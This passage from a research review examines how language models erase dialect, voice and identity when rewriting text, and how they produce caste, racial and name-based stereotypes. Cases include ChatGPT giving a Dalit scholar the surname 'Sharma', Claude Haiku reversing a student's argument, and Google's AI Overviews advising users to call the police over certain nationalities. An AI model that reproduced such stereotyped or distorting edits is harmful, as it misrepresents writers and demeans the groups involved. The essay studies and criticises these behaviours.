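The request above has three markers: "kindly," "do the needful" and "revert back." If the rewrite keeps only "revert back," the rate is $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. If it reads "Please complete the task and respond promptly," the rate is 1.

Navneet and colleagues report an average erasure rate of 10.3% across all prompts, but also that the models erased 53.1% of marker instances under the baseline prompt. Differences between prompts explain little of this gap, since the average under the baseline prompt was 11.6%. The main reason seems to be that the two figures have different denominators. The erasure rate is undefined for a text without markers, yet the reported statistics cover all 1,490 texts for each model. If texts without markers were counted as zero, they would lower the average, and both baseline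 figures would fit if about 22% of the texts, or some 325, contained markers.

According to the sample description, every selected text had at least one marker, but the program found only 624 instances in 1,490 texts. Excluding the American texts still leaves 951 texts, more than the number of markers found. The 53% figure is therefore the better guide for someone whose email contains such expressions.

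Rewriting erased 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly" and "respected sir", compared with 56.3% of grammatical markers and 37.1% of vocabulary. Navneet and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can drop a polite formula without changing the content of a message. The baseline prompt may also contribute, since asking for a more professional text partly means asking for a different tone. The list has only 33 politeness markers, so one frequent word could account for much of the result.

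The preservation prompt reduced average erasure by 29% compared with the baseline. Much of that improvement came from leaving out the word "professional," since the neutral prompt had already reduced erasure by 19%. If the same 29% reduction applied to marker instances, the models would still erase about 38% of them. Some surviving markers may also have lost their force. In Mistral-7B's rewrites, "kindly" or a similar word survived but became a generic courtesy in 23% of cases, up from 8%, and the formula counts these cases as fully preserved.

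In a trial on 200 texts, the researchers made the models copy marked expressions into the output, which reduced erasure by 47%. The method requires a list of the expressions in advance, so it cannot protect phrases the developers don't know.

A model with a low erasure rate can still produce a poor rewrite. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but its rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.589 on a scale where 1 means identical. Mistral-7B had the highest erasure rate, 20.5%, and the highest similarity, 0.857. A model that left texts unchanged would have a low erasure rate and high similarity, so Qwen3-8B must have changed a good deal besides the markers.

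### One polished style

Much of a writer's voice lies in habits that few readers notice, such as how often the writer uses contractions or commas. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured 13 such features in 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts.

When prompted to improve a story while keeping its meaning, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewrites also used longer and more varied words. In one story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying," which makes the writer sound calmer.

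Asking the models to "rewrite" the story had almost the same effect as asking them to improve it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, but most features still moved in the same direction. This instruction limited increases more than losses. It roughly halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

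Telling the model to keep the author's voice sometimes seemed to backfire. One writer had described noticing that a stranger online had changed their name to "disgusting trash" and asking if they were okay. Claude, given this instruction, added "Something inside me shifted" and a passage about a deep, almost instinctive need to see other people doing well, both more literary than anything the writer had expressed.

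van Nuenen also tested whether the style of a rewrite was still close enough to the original to pick it out from all 300 stories. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. The test had no human editor for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss is peculiar to models. Earlier models also made texts more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that rewriting by models such as GPT-3.5 reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

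A more uniform style can make it harder to tell where a writer comes from. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to guess the native language of a paper's authors from its title and abstract. They treated American and British English as separate classes, alongside French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. GPT-4o then rewrote 400 abstracts from each of three periods, 50 per class. The table shows the results for one classifier, averaged over three prompts that ranged from proofreading to a full rewrite. The numbers of abstracts in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

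| Period | British abstracts recognized as British | All abstracts classed as American | All abstracts classed as Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 56% before, 11% after | 58 before, 114 after | 47 before, 86 after |
| 2016–2022 | 32% before, 7% after | 44 before, 105 after | 84 before, 131 after |
| 2023–2025 | 28% before, 5% after | 85 before, 97 after | 106 before, 168 after |

The British result is the most informative because British authors write in their first language, so a model has no second-language errors to correct. After rewriting, the classifier labeled more abstracts American in every period, which supports Utami and Sasano's conclusion that rewriting steers text toward American English. But it also labeled many more Korean, and in the two later periods Korean was a more common label than American. A second classifier labeled fewer of the newest abstracts American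 after rewriting, about 55 instead of 75. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the British signal disappeared than that American English replaced it.

The labels are also imprecise, because the researchers estimated each author's native language from their name and the country of their institution. A British author with a Chinese name would not count as British. A loss of variety also coincided with earlier technology. On abstracts not rewritten for the experiment, accuracy fell from 72.8% in the oldest period to 65.0% in the middle one, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. It then fell less, to 63.3%.

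### When a polish changes the message

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compare models' revisions with human ones, which van Nuenen's test did not do. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions usually changed the share of any word class by less than 5%, but the models reduced pronouns by 31% to 56% even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

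Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported the conclusion. The feedback may have encouraged larger edits because it covered claims and evidence as well as wording, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models' revisions became even more alike without it.

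Software that scores similarity in meaning may miss such a reversal. The usual method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the lists are. Sourati and van Nuenen both take high scores as evidence that the content was preserved. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model as van Nuenen but interpret the shift in embeddings between drafts as a change in meaning. Embeddings reflect both style and content, and a sentence with "benefits" and "drawbacks" swapped still shares nearly all its words with the original. A high score therefore cannot show that a model kept the writer's point, or a particular word that mattered to the writer.

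Polishing can also hide a writer's attitude. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four open models polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. A classifier trained on human writing rated both versions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time, and the toxicity score fell from 0.93 to 0.01.

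For the original messages, the classifier's toxicity ratings had a correlation of 0.830 with people's ratings. After Llama polished the messages, the correlation fell to 0.345. The effect depended heavily on the model and the request.

| Request | Llama 3.1 8B: words changed | Llama 3.1 8B: toxicity signal kept | Qwen3 14B: words changed | Qwen3 14B: toxicity signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | 6% | 98% | 3% | 100% |
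| Polish but keep the tone | 37% | 64% | 2% | 100% |
| Polish | 36% | 42% | 10% | 94% |
| Sound more professional | 63% | 28% | 29% | 60% |

The grammar results look far better here than in the student essays. This prompt included an instruction to change nothing but the grammar, and the messages came without feedback that might have led to other changes. Such an instruction would probably help users who want only their typos fixed.

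Chen and Chen then trained a new classifier on polished messages to test whether it could learn to detect the hidden hostility. It recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, because mild and hostile messages had become nearly identical. In a simulation where half of the senders polished their messages with Llama, a system that ranked messages by toxicity found 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used Llama.

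All the readers in this study were programs, and people might notice more than they did. Whether the loss is harmful also depends on whose interests count. A writer who has calmed down may be glad that the model removed an insult, but a moderator or the message's target may need to know how hostile the sender was.

### Removing the word "Dalit"

Many people from the castes that Indians once treated as "untouchable" call themselves Dalit, often as a political choice. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's July 2026 audit, *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, tested whether chatbots keep the word when they polish a professional text. One email began "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher." Gemini's version kept the surname but removed "Dalit." It also changed a "Dalit doctor" named Anjali Pawar into a resident who treats marginalized communities, which attributes the disadvantage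 to her patients instead of her.

Claude was inconsistent. It wrote "As a Dalit physician" for Anjali Pawar in one run, but deleted "Dalit" from Sita Paswan's biography in another. Grok was more likely to keep "Dalit" for all three people, and it presented caste as relevant to their expertise.

This is very weak evidence about how often each chatbot removes the word, because the audit describes texts about only three people and gives neither counts nor model versions. Claude's varying answers show that a single run can mislead. The deletions still matter, since Liu and colleagues point out that one output can sometimes be enough to establish erasure. Keeping "Dalit" is clearly better here, because the sentence is just as professional with it. The word is also correct in every variety of English, so no rule of grammar or spelling explains its removal.

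### The case for standard English

The best defence of these tools is that people ask for standard English and have good reasons to want it. Some readers outside South Asia will not know what "the needful" means, and may read "revert" as "return to an earlier state" rather than "reply". A writer who wants an answer from them gains little by keeping these expressions.

Clearer writing can also have material benefits. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labor market. Researchers offered a randomly chosen group a tool that found common errors and suggested corrections. The jobseekers in this group had fewer mistakes in their résumés, and employers hired more of them. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black American users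 of writing tools. Many valued the help in sounding professional, although some found the corrections alienating.

The defence that the writer asked for the edit fails when the model changes more than the writer requested. For example, a model might change a student's argument when asked only to correct the grammar, or give someone a more literary personality when asked to keep their voice. The defence also fails when the writer already uses a suitable standard of English. A British scientist may have good reasons to adopt American conventions for an American journal, but asking for a proofread is not a reason to switch to them.

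A request for professional English also does not justify removing "Dalit" from a biography. That would require believing that the word itself is unprofessional, which is a judgment about the group. In the Indian office email, if both sender and recipient use Indian English, "kindly" can express a respect for rank that "please" does not, so replacing it makes the message less precise for the recipient.

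Control over the edits also matters. The tool in the résumé experiment offered suggestions, so jobseekers could reject corrections they disliked. When a chatbot returns a whole new text, the writer has to find each change, and a missing word is harder to notice than an added one. The résumé result is therefore good evidence for helping people correct errors, but weaker evidence for complete rewrites.

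### What the rewrites reveal about cause

Like the prompt experiments, most of these studies tested finished assistants, so they cannot show which stage of model-building is responsible, as van Nuenen says. The similar results across three companies' models suggest a common cause, which could be overlapping web text or similar post-training.

Navneet and colleagues attribute the differences between their five models to training data and preference tuning. They describe both Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B as heavily tuned, but these models had the highest and lowest erasure rates. They suggest that Qwen's tuning included more varieties of English. They did not test this. The five models also differ in their pretraining text and architecture, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

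As a control without polishing, Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back with ordinary translation software. This changed 21% of the words but kept 92% of the toxicity signal. When Qwen2.5 7B polished the messages, it changed 25% of the words and kept only 76% of the signal, so rewording alone does not explain the loss. The polishing models remove particular things, such as profanity, which Llama deleted from 82% of the messages that contained it. They could have learned to make these edits from edited prose in pretraining, from the judges in preference tuning, or from both.

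Some evidence from newly generated text suggests that post-training makes models write less like humans. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with human writing, and a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning did best overall. Decoding also mattered, as GPT-3.5 in its text-completion mode did very well at a temperature of 1 and very badly at 0, where a model always takes the most probable word. However, these models were not editing anyone's text, and a tuned model that writes in a narrow style might still be able to preserve someone else's.

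The judges' preference for typical text, described in the theory section, is a possible mechanism, since a model tuned to it would replace unusual phrases with ordinary ones. One of van Nuenen's results fits this explanation. All three models' rewrites were more predictable than the originals, even though their vocabulary was more varied, when predictability was measured with GPT-2, an early model without preference tuning. The result fits only loosely, because GPT-5.4 changed the 13 style features least but increased predictability most.

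Researchers could test the mechanism by having each published checkpoint of Olmo 3 polish the same Indian, Nigerian and British emails. The pretrained model would need a different prompt, such as a list of originals paired with lightly edited versions for it to continue. If the pretrained model kept "kindly" and the preference-tuned model deleted it, the later training stages would be at least partly responsible. If the pretrained model already deleted it, the researchers would have to check whether the example edits had taught it to do so.

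## Cases and measurements from deployed systems

Researchers who study rewriting choose their texts and repeat their requests, but when an ordinary user gets a biased output, the evidence is often a single screenshot and a sentence or two from the company. In the two cases below, journalists then ran their own tests.

### A fellowship application signed "Sharma"

The sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to improve the English of his application for a postdoctoral fellowship in India. ChatGPT did, but it also gave him the surname Sharma. "Singha" can mark its bearer as Dalit, while Indians associate "Sharma" with privileged castes. *MIT Technology Review* reported the case in an investigation published on October 1, 2025 (Italian edition: Christopher 2025, *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*).

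*Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (Nirmender, 2026) dates the incident to 2023. But it links to the magazine's October 2025 article, according to which Singha applied "in March." That most naturally means March 2025.

The edit is a harmful rewrite by almost any norm, because it put a false name on a formal document. The choice of name also matters because surnames can affect hiring. Nirmender cites a 2007 experiment in which Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent identical job applications to more than 500 Indian companies. Applicants with Dalit surnames received callbacks at about two thirds the rate of those with upper-caste surnames. Discrimination by employers doesn't excuse the edit, even if some applicants might do better under the name Sharma.

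Nirmender attributes the change to word frequency. "Sharma" appears far more often than "Singha" in faculty lists, bylines and institutional correspondence, so a model trained on such text gives it a higher probability as an academic's name. This is consistent with the pretraining objective, but Nirmender gives no counts, and outsiders cannot count names in OpenAI's training text.

According to the magazine, the application did not contain Singha's surname, and ChatGPT apparently expanded the "s" in the email address. If so, the model added a missing surname rather than replacing one it had read. Frequency could then explain why it chose "Sharma", but not why it supplied a surname. A careful human editor would have left the space blank or asked, but an assistant whose training rewards letters that look finished might guess.

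The guess could also turn a modest skew in the training text into a complete one. Suppose that 30% of the Indian academics in the text whose surnames begin with S are called Sharma, and that every other surname in that group is less common. A model that always picks the most probable name would call all of them Sharma and be wrong 70% of the time. On this account, the name comes from the training text, while the guess and the certainty come from the methods used to build the model. One output is not enough to confirm this. Someone would have to repeat the request many times, with and without the email address, and compare an open model before and after post-training.

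### GPT-5 and 105 sentences about caste

*MIT Technology Review* also tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, on 105 English sentences with a missing word. The model chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them, or 76%. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate recounts that it often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit." For sentences about someone clever, it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin," the highest-ranking caste.

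A model that chose at random between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped answer would pick the stereotype in about 52 of the 105 sentences and would almost never reach GPT-5's 80. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-5's score of 76% runs from about 67% to 83%, but it accounts only for random variation in the model's answers to sentences like these, not for how the sentences were chosen. Few users ask a chatbot to fill in the caste of a sewage cleaner, so the score does not measure how often GPT-5 gives stereotyped answers in ordinary conversations.

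The norm is easier to defend here than in most forced-choice tests, because a model can decline to answer and no fact justifies assuming that a clever person is a Brahmin. Some readers might call "Dalit" the accurate answer for sewage work, since caste still pushes people into that job in India. The magazine found that the older GPT-4o refused many of the same prompts, while GPT-5 rarely did. Newer training text is unlikely to have made the stereotype acceptable, which suggests that post-training caused the change in refusals, though the two models also differ in other ways.

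The preference for Sharma does not seem limited to OpenAI's models either. In the July 2026 caste audit, Grok, Gemini and Claude all gave dominant-caste surnames to "the most intelligent engineer in the office."

### "I'm alone with a…"

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries displayed above its search results, are written by a language model that draws on web pages. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that the advice in these summaries varied greatly depending on whom people said they were alone with. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this on August 20 in an article for the magazine *Futurism*, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African," the summary advised them to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that company is only a concern if it feels threatening,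 then went back to advising them to leave the area.

The case's best-known contrast, between tea for a Briton and the police for an Algerian, compares answers to searches in different languages. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) summarizes the *Futurism* tests, in which the query about a Briton was in English. The Algerian example comes from a video that the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted on August 23. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) quotes both of the comedian's searches, which are in French.

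| Person named in the search | Language | Advice in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A Briton | English | Offer tea and remark on the weather |
| An African | English | Lock the door and call emergency services if unsafe |
| An Indian | English | Leave the area or call emergency services |
| An Italian | French | Enjoy the Italian charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe |
| An Algerian | French | Call the police, or text an emergency number, if you feel in danger |

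The English rows are enough to show the problem. They form matched pairs, and few people would reject the norm that a stranger's nationality is no reason to call the police. The two French rows form a separate pair, but they differ less than the retelling suggests, because the Italian answer also mentions feeling unsafe.

Religion had a similar effect. When Bhaskar Mitra, who researches search engines, typed "am alone with a muslim" into Google, its AI Overview gave a response that Mitra calls horribly Islamophobic (Mitra, 2026, *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*). Replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce a similar response, though other users reported harmful answers about other religions. Mitra suggests that results vary with place, time and user, and that Google may also sample its answers at random instead of always showing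 the most probable one.

The errors in Google's summaries fell mostly on people from outside the West, but there were exceptions. In HuffPost's tests, as reported by Hajdari (2026) in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, a search about a Haitian produced the sensible reply that nationality "doesn't change the fact that you are simply with another person." A search about someone from Virginia Beach, in the United States, produced a warning.

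Google replied on X on August 20 that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. By August 26, HuffPost found that the system now responded to the same searches by asking for more context or answering in general terms. Six days is too short to pretrain a large model again, so Google probably changed something applied after pretraining, such as a filter, the model's instructions or the rule for when to show a summary. Such a change can stop the harm without altering what the model associates with Africans.

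### What set off the warnings

Google told *Futurism* that the word "alone" triggered the warnings and that they affected more than one group. Both statements may be true, but neither explains why the searches about a Briton and an African gave different results. Both searches contained "alone", so something else in the system must have responded to the nationality.

The two causes, training text and safety tuning, could combine. A developer has good reason to make a system alert to people in danger, and someone who types "I'm alone with" may be frightened. Suppose that, without the word "alone," the model would warn 1% of the time when a search mentions a Briton and 3% when it mentions an African, because crime reports in its training text mention Africans more often. Suppose also that safety tuning adds 4 to the log-odds of a warning whenever a search contains "alone."

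| | Briton | African |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning without "alone" | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of a warning with "alone" | 36% | 63% |
| Result if the system always picks the likelier answer | No warning | Warning |

In this invented example, a gap of two percentage points grows to 27 and then becomes a complete split. The same mechanism would explain Google's remark about "alone" and the difference between groups. If the system sampled its answers instead, the middle row would apply and different users would get different answers, as Mitra observed. The mechanism would also make this a case of compounding in which a well-meant safety measure causes much of the harm. Only Google has the records that could confirm this.

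Biased answers may also come from web pages retrieved during a search. Google gave that explanation for an earlier English case, in which users compared "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" with the same question about a black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* reports that Katie Miller, a former communications director to the US vice president, called the answer "peak woke." Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and that Gemini did not give it when asked directly. If Google was right, the skew came from data outside the training corpus, so an audit of that corpus would miss it.

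Retrieval alone explains the August case less convincingly, because chatbots showed a similar pattern. The French outlet Next extended the comedian's experiment to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Saliou reports that all three favored the Western nationalities tested and disfavored several African ones, to varying degrees. All three also portrayed *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous from the start, which she attributes to how common anti-Roma racism is.

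According to Hajdari, though, only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement, and Next had to rephrase it as a question before ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer. Asking whether one should worry, for example, invites the model to discuss danger, so the rephrased versions may have brought out a stereotype that the bare statement would not. Next's test is evidence that the association extends beyond one company, but it used prompts for a French audience, so it is weaker evidence about English.

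### What OpenAI measured across names

Unlike journalists, a company can examine a large sample of real requests. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). Because ChatGPT can remember a user's name, they gave the model the same request under different names, some more common among men or women and others in particular ethnic groups. A second language model then compared the replies and judged whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype.

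When asked for five simple projects for "ECE," GPT-3.5 suggested early childhood education projects to a user called Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user called William. Each reply would look normal to the person who received it.

Such differences turned up in roughly 0.1% of cases on average, and in up to about 1% for the worst combinations of task and model. The older GPT-3.5 did worst, and open-ended tasks such as writing stories produced more stereotypes than other tasks. Even low rates add up for regular users and for products with many users. A million requests would produce 1,000 cases at a rate of 0.1% and 10,000 at 1%. A person who sent 1,000 requests, each with an independent 0.1% risk, would have a 63% chance of at least one such case.

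These figures are history now. The study appeared in October 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the models it tested. Its limits also matter for how people quote it:

- It measures differences between users, so it cannot detect a bias that every user receives. If Jessica and William both ask for a story about a girl from Lagos and both get a story about poverty, the difference between them is zero.
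- It covered mainly English requests, common US names and four broad ethnic groups, so a change from Singha to Sharma falls outside it.
- The judge was itself a language model. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race, so the racial figures are less certain.

Eloundou and colleagues also provide evidence about causes, reporting that post-training, including reinforcement learning, significantly reduced harmful stereotypes linked to users' names. Barnhart and colleagues, by contrast, found that preference tuning hardly changed covert associations with African American English. The two results may be compatible, because names indicate a person's group more openly than dialect does. The studies also measured different things in different models.

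Developers publish more recent bias scores in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models, but these benchmark scores do not measure how often models give biased replies in actual use. Claude Opus 4.6's 99.7% on BBQ, for example, does not imply 3,000 biased replies per million requests, because researchers wrote the test's questions to elicit stereotypes. Most real requests are less likely to elicit them, but they also leave far more room for stereotypes that no answer key covers. The OpenAI study is older and narrower, but its 0.1% is much closer to a rate for actual use.

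### How sharing distorts the picture

Nobody can recover a rate like that from screenshots, because people choose which answers to post. Let $r$ be the true share of biased answers, $f$ the chance that someone who gets a biased answer posts it, and $g$ the chance that someone who gets an ordinary answer posts that. The share of biased answers among the posts is then

$$\frac{r f}{r f + (1-r)\,g}$$

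If one answer in 1,000 is biased, and users post half of the biased answers but only one in 1,000 of the others, then about a third of the posted answers will be biased. A reader who judged the system by these posts would overestimate its rate of biased answers more than 300-fold.

When other people can reproduce a failure, that is some evidence of how common it is. At a true rate of 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one biased answer. The *Futurism* journalists and Mitra each reproduced the Google result, and they are unlikely to have typed the phrase thousands of times, so the failure must have been common for those searches in that week. It may still have affected a tiny fraction of all Google searches, since few people type such a sentence. News coverage tends not to distinguish the failure rate for one search from the rate for Google's AI overall,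 though the two are very different.

Public cases also overrepresent biases that show in a single answer relative to those that appear only when someone compares two. The Google answers spread because they were short, shocking and easy for anyone to try, and Singha could spot the error because people know their own names. Jessica had no reason to suspect that William would get engineering projects. When a landlord's chatbot asks an applicant for a guarantor, that applicant never sees the letter that went to somebody else.

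## Studies with people: how outputs are judged and what they change

Counts of biased outputs don't measure how people respond to them. A speaker of Jamaican English may find a chatbot's reply condescending or be pleased that the reply fits what they meant, and a manager may follow a biased recommendation or ignore it. Researchers study these responses by asking people to rate a model's replies, write with its help or make decisions with its advice.

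### Native speakers rate ChatGPT's replies

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to judge replies to messages written in their own variety. The study compared Standard American and Standard British English with eight other varieties: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. The messages were letters, texts and social media posts about daily life. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date.

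Each participant rated 12 replies on nine five-point scales. At least 11 people took part for each variety, and together they rated 879 examples. The table compares GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight varieties with its replies to the two standard ones.

| Quality | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
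| Comprehension of the message | 9% lower |
| Naturalness | 8% lower |
| Respect | 10% higher |

These percentages compare average ratings, so they don't mean that a quarter of the replies were demeaning. If replies to the standard varieties averaged 2 out of 5, a 25% gap would put the others at 2.5. Speakers of African American English were the exception on stereotyping and saw no more of it than speakers of the standard varieties did. To explain the unexpected result for respect, Fleisig and colleagues suggest that participants may hear standard English as more respectful, which would mean that some of them welcomed replies written in it.

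Participants rated only replies to their own variety, so the gaps also reflect differences between groups of people. Nigerians may be quicker than Americans to notice condescension, or may use the scale differently. The messages also differed in type, with Reddit posts for the standard varieties and letters for most of the others. A cleaner test would have the same speakers rate replies to matched pairs of messages.

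Telling a model to reply in the user's own variety of English can make its replies more stereotyping. By default, GPT-3.5's replies kept 78% of the distinctive features in Standard American messages, 16% of those in Indian English and 2% of those in Jamaican English. When the researchers told it to match the writer's style, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but participants rated them 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean speaker found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply slightly cringeworthy. A model may therefore have learned a variety partly as a caricature, which it can reproduce when told to use that variety.

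### Writing with suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied what happens when people write with a model's help. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly chose some of them to get short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. All participants wrote in English about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

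| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more, based on the gain per accepted suggestion, which was lower for Indians. The difference in time saved was not statistically significant and slightly favored Indians. They also report that Indians modified suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5%, compared with 59.4%). They tested this gap by resampling their data 100 times and treating each resample as a new observation, a method that can make almost any gap significant. The percentages varied by more than 4 points between resamples, so chance could easily explain the gap.

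The evidence for a drift toward American style is better. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. To see which group's writing moved more, the researchers compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations and American writing toward unassisted Indian writing by 0.12, both small effects. The calculation treated thousands of pairs of texts from 118 people as independent, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels imply.

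The emails provide separate evidence. A classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when they were written without suggestions, but only 60% of the time with them. The email task did not involve food or festivals, so a loss of cultural references cannot explain the drop. Corrected grammar is also unlikely to explain it, because grammatical errors in the Indian texts did not fall significantly.

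GPT-4o's suggestions seem to have influenced how participants described things more than what they chose to describe. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as the favorite festival, but 5 of the 36 Indian participants who had suggestions wrote about Christmas, about the same share as among those who had none (3 of 24). One text about Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with them called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth."

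### How readers see the writer

A change of style matters more if it changes what readers think of the writer. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. Separately, 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

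Readers rated writers who used AI as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme (by 4.5) and less angry (by 3.7). The lower anger ratings suggest that people, like the classifiers in the polishing experiments, can miss some of a writer's hostility. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high with AI, which would raise a probability of 80% to 94%. Readers also thought these writers were richer, better educated and slightly more likely to be White.

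Much of the change in readers' impressions came from paragraphs that the models wrote from scratch. Impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points when a model had only the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, compared with 6.0 points when it improved the writer's own paragraph.

Writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. They liked the idea of sounding clearer but generally not of AI changing how readers saw their opinions, emotions or background. To test whether writers simply didn't know about such changes, Röttger and colleagues showed warnings to some of another 669 writers. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or preferred the AI version. Accepting a polished text is therefore weak evidence that the writer welcomes every change, since many people may tolerate an unwanted change to get clearer prose.

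The changes also affected readers' behavior and opinions. In a game with real money, 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's writer, and they entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. Among another 7,996 readers, AI versions shifted opinions by 1.41 points out of 100 more than human versions did. Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself is responsible. But the models changed weak paragraphs the most, so readers may have responded partly to the poor quality of the originals.

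### Following a biased recommendation

Many companies rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States, who chose three of five candidates for a job. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified, so picking three usually meant favoring one group.

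Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers randomly assigned the direction of the bias, the groups being compared and the status of the job. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | AI favored White candidates | Participants favored White candidates |
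|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI recommendations, participants reviewing job candidates showed no significant racial preference. With biased recommendations, they reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly and reduced a severe one only slightly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them. Hiring experience and scores on a test of unconscious associations made no detectable difference. Participants who took that test before reviewing candidates seemed to choose candidates who defied stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

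The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and nobody's job was at stake. A recommendation can easily decide a tie, but the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because the AI recommended someone else.

The moderate bias came from tests of three real models that rank résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that GPT-3.5 recommended a callback 2.12 percentage points more often for names associated with White people than for names associated with Black people. Models released from July 2024 onward showed either no significant gap or one in favor of Black applicants. If reviewers followed GPT-3.5's advice exactly, Black applicants would get about two fewer callbacks per hundred applications than White applicants. With a newer model, the gap might disappear or reverse.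 Wilson and colleagues show that people follow a biased system, but the harm in practice depends on which system an employer uses.

### Changing minds, and for how long

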